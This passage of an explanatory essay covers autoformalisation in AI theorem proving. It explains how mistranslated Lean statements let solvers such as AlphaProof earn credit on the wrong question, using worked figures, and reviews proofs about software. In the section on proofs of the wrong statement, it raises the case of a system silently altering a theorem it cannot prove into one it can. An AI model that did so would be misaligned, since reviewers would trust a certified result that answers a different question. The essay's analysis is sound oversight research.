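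This check could approve a translation with a completely different meaning, because any two true statements are equivalent in Lean's logic. For example, a solver that can prove both "2 + 2 = 4" and "there are infinitely many primes" can also prove that they are equivalent. A weaker solver is more likely to succeed only when the two statements are similar, so a stronger solver could make this check worse.

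The finished translator turned about a million problems into some 80 million formal statements, with many versions of each problem. This took the equivalent of about 100,000 days on one of Google's AI chips, compared with 80,000 for AlphaProof's main training. Before the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, experts checked the translator's versions of 50 olympiad problems and found 60% correct. It got 81% right in algebra and 77% in number theory, but only 33% in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. If the error rate was similar in the training data, millions of the formal statements misstated the original problems.

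Misstated problems were still useful because AlphaProof learned only from proofs and disproofs that Lean had confirmed. Suppose a problem asks for a proof that n² + n is always even, and the translator writes n² + 1 instead. AlphaProof is told at random to prove or disprove each statement it attempts. It can disprove this one with n = 2, and it learns from the disproof even though the formula is wrong.

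AlphaProof also trains on statements that deliberately differ from the target. For a hard problem, a language model writes hundreds of thousands of variants, such as simpler cases, generalisations and possible intermediate steps. Training on these variants raised the share of past olympiad problems that AlphaProof solved from 44%, with a long search alone, to 58%. But AlphaProof still had to solve each problem as originally stated to get credit.

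AlphaProof is not human-blind, because its network was trained first on a large body of code and mathematical writing and then on human-written proofs. Its translator was also a general-purpose language model, probably much larger than the solver. The pair is still good evidence that a solver can learn from bad translations, but we can infer little from it about how weak a translator can be.

### Why experts translated the olympiad problems by hand

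At the 2024 olympiad, experts translated the five problems outside geometry into formal language by hand. DeepMind had consulted the mathematicians who would judge the solutions, and they cared mainly about the system's ability to solve formal problems, not its ability to translate. Contestants may also receive the problems in their own language.

The translator's error rate would also have been a good reason. With a 60% chance of success on each problem, and independent errors, it would have translated all five correctly only about 8% of the time. Even the experts struggled with the fifth problem, in combinatorics, and their attempts on the first day failed. In a side experiment, the automatic translator succeeded on problems 1, 2 and 6. AlphaProof solved the same three, after two to three days of training on each. The automatic translator and AlphaProof together might therefore have solved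 those three, but someone would still have had to check which translations were right.

Some of the problems required finding an answer, such as every function with a certain property. For each of these, Gemini 1.5 Pro suggested 500 answers, and AlphaProof spent up to ten minutes trying to refute each one. It eliminated 99% of the wrong answers to problem 1 and 98% of those to problem 2, but only 7% of those to problem 6. The correct answer was always among the suggestions.

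A strong solver can evidently make good use of a very unreliable partner, as long as the partner's mistakes produce false statements. Here a wrong guess produced a false statement because the experts had stated the question correctly.

### Proofs of the wrong statement

A misstated problem is often easier to prove or disprove than the intended one. A missing condition can make a statement false, and contradictory conditions make any conclusion provable. An invented example is a theorem that begins "let n be an even number with n = 7". No such number exists, so any conclusion about n follows, and a solver can get credit for a one-line proof without solving the intended problem. Hubert and colleagues found both kinds of error in miniF2F, a public set of school competition problems used to compare provers. They corrected their copy and warned against comparing their scores directly with results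 on other versions.

Such errors are harder to spot in unsolved problems, because nobody knows the correct answer. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) presents a public collection of mathematical problems in Lean, many of them open, and classifies misstatements by their source. The translator may mistranslate a precise sentence, the sentence may omit details that a reader would fill in, or the sentence may not express what its author intended.

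One of its examples is Problem 978 on a website that collects the problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős. It concerns a polynomial f of degree k, and asks whether infinitely many whole numbers n make f(n) *(k − 2)-power-free*, which means that no prime raised to the power k − 2 divides it. Attempts to write this in Lean showed that the question needed several more conditions. A polynomial of degree 5 shows why:

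f(n) = n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4) + 8

A product of five consecutive whole numbers is always a multiple of 8, so f(n) is too. Since 8 = 2³, the cube of a prime divides every value of f, and the answer to the question is no. The revised problem excludes polynomials of this kind. It also requires k to be greater than 3, because with k = 3 no prime may divide f(n). f(n) would then have to be 1 or −1, and a cubic polynomial takes those values at most six times.

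A solver could use either observation to refute the original wording, and a proof checker would accept the refutation. A mathematician would immediately see that Erdős did not mean to include such cases, and a language model might infer this too, but a human-blind solver would have no basis for choosing the harder question he intended.

The project behind *Formal Conjectures* periodically runs AI systems on its statements, and each run may solve problems or lead to revisions. An unexpectedly easy proof is a sign that the statement should be rechecked. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cites one run in which an agent attempted all 353 Erdős problems then in the collection and resolved nine. All nine may be genuine, but a few misstatements could distort such a small count. If 2% of the 353 statements had been misstated in ways that made them easy to resolve, they alone could have produced seven successes.

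One precaution is to settle the statement before the solver starts. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes AI agents that formalised results from two research papers, with the target theorems supplied in a separate file. They proved all seven theorems, which cover four Erdős problems, in about 27,000 lines of Lean. In another project, agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in just under two weeks. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, a program then confirmed that the theorem they had proved matched the statement already in Mathlib. This safeguard is reliable only when someone has already stated the problem correctly.

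Without a fixed statement, people may not notice what a solver has changed. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) reports a case in which Aristotle, a theorem prover from the company Harmonic, produced a complete formal proof from a ChatGPT draft that had a gap. The mathematicians discovered the gap only afterwards. They had to translate the Lean proof back into ordinary mathematics to learn that Aristotle had replaced a faulty construction with one that worked. This change was harmless because the theorem itself stayed the same. But if a system changed a theorem it could not prove into one it could, the checker would accept that proof as well.

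Aristotle also produced the proof that resolved Erdős Problem #728. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) calls this the first recognised case of an AI system solving an Erdős problem autonomously. The proof at first existed only in Lean, so somebody ran Aristotle again to simplify it before a written version appeared. Aristotle had worked from a response by GPT-5.2 Pro, a general language model, so this success is little evidence about solvers that lack human concepts.

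Published cases are also a poor guide to how often misstatements occur. Mathematicians closely examine a claimed solution to a well-known problem, which exposes misstatements, but they may never look at a solution to a routine problem. Projects are more likely to announce the theorems they proved than the statements they had to discard.

### How many successes answer the wrong question

Suppose a translator states 1,000 problems formally, 800 of them faithfully, and the solver settles 10% of the faithful statements and 60% of the misstatements. The solver then settles 80 faithful statements and 120 misstatements, so 60% of its successes are on misstated problems, although only 20% of the statements were wrong. These figures are invented, but AlphaProof did often settle incorrect translations quickly.

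The ratio of wrong-question to right-question successes is

(misstatements / faithful statements) × (share of misstatements settled / share of faithful statements settled)

In this case it is (20/80) × (60/10) = 1.5, or three wrong-question successes for every two right ones. The next table varies the assumptions:

| Solver and problems | Faithful statements | Faithful ones settled | Misstatements settled | Successes that answer the wrong question |
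|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original solver | 80% | 10% | 60% | 60% |
| Stronger solver, same problems | 80% | 90% | 95% | 21% |
| Stronger solver, harder problems | 80% | 5% | 50% | 71% |
| Stronger solver, problems also harder to translate | 60% | 5% | 50% | 87% |
| Original solver, better translator | 95% | 10% | 60% | 24% |

On a fixed set of problems, the stronger solver lowers the share of misstatements among settled problems. The original solver had already settled most of the easy misstatements, so nearly all the new successes are on faithful statements. However strong the solver becomes, the share cannot fall below the translator's error rate of 20%, which it reaches when the solver settles everything. The share may also rise before it falls. A very weak solver that settles 1% of the faithful statements and 2% of the misstatements has a share of only 33%, which would rise to 60% as the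 solver improved to match the original one in the table.

However, people usually give a better solver problems that are hard for it, so the share of faithful statements it settles drops again. Harder problems may also be harder to translate, as combinatorics was for AlphaProof's translator. A stronger solver could therefore appear to make the translator worse when only the choice of problems had changed.

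A better translator helps in every case. With the original solver, raising the share of faithful statements from 80% to 95% helps almost as much as the enormous improvement in the solver.

Even where the share falls, the stronger solver creates more work for reviewers, because wrong-question successes rise from 120 to 190 and are scattered among 910 successes instead of 200. An unexpectedly easy proof also stops being a useful warning. When the original solver succeeds, the chance that the problem is misstated rises from 20% to 60%, which is a good reason to reread the statement. When the stronger solver succeeds, the chance rises only to 21%. Developers could restore some of the warning by running an old, weak solver first, since a supposedly hard problem that it solves in a minute may be misstated.

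### Machine-checked proofs about existing software

The same division of labour is being tested in software verification, on questions of practical importance. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to the Russian technology site OpenNET (*Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI*, 2026). Nobody could read them all, so their value depends on whether the stated properties are the right ones.

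Most of the human judgement behind those properties predated the project. Programmers had already written *fuzz tests*, small programs that feed a library huge numbers of generated inputs and check for crashes. The project automatically converted these tests into formal statements, each covering every input up to 64 megabytes, not just the inputs that a test tried. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the property as the program exiting normally, without crashing, making a memory error or failing an assertion (a check that a programmer wrote into the code).

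This approach leaves little room for a misstatement, because almost everyone agrees that software shouldn't crash, and people can review one general rule instead of 239 separate ones. But the guarantee is modest. A library that unpacks compressed files could return the wrong file and still exit normally, and the proof would hold unless the test contained an assertion about the contents. According to OpenNET, the proofs also don't cover problems caused by running several threads at once, linking to other code when the program runs, or faulty hardware.

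More ambitious properties need a reference to be checked against. As part of the same project, the researchers produced an interpreter for a subset of Python, with a proof that it follows a formal description of Python's behavior. They ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both the interpreter and CPython, the standard implementation of Python. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the roughly 850 differences were known edge cases. Because the interpreter provably follows the formal description, this comparison also tests whether the description is accurate. The comparison works well for Python because a trusted implementation already exists.

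Claude also found hundreds of bugs that earlier testing had missed. A bug report is easier to trust than a proof of safety, because if the solver supplies an input that crashes the program, anyone can run it. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss an Anthropic engineer who asked Claude Opus 5.5 to formalise a program and got 16 sets of fixes from a few short prompts. They accept that the bugs were real, but argue that such a run can't show that the program is correct, because a proof covers only the model and the specification it was written for. Their employer sells verification services and benefits from this conclusion, but the argument is sound. It is therefore safer to use a pair with a weak translator to search for faults than to certify that there are none.

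People had a larger part in a project on Signal, the encrypted messaging system. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes specifications in Lean under human guidance. Other agents then search for proofs without human help, and the system accepts a proof only if Lean confirms that it establishes the approved specification. The properties include *forward secrecy*, meaning that someone who steals today's keys still can't read yesterday's messages. These properties are much closer to what users want from Signal than the absence of crashes is.

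The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, including a formal description of how the processor works. Reviewers therefore have about 1/250 as much to read, but still far more than the few lines that state the Riemann hypothesis. At 100 lines an hour, one reviewer would need about 260 hours. This work grows when people ask for guarantees that take more lines to state. A stronger solver would not add to it, because the length of the specification depends on the property and the processor, not on the difficulty of the proof.

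A strong solver can also help reviewers check the specification. Developers can put a known bug back into the program and ask the solver to prove that the program meets the specification. If it succeeds, the specification does not rule out that bug. A weak solver that finds no proof may have missed one, but if a strong solver proves that the altered program violates the specification, reviewers know that the specification covers at least that bug.
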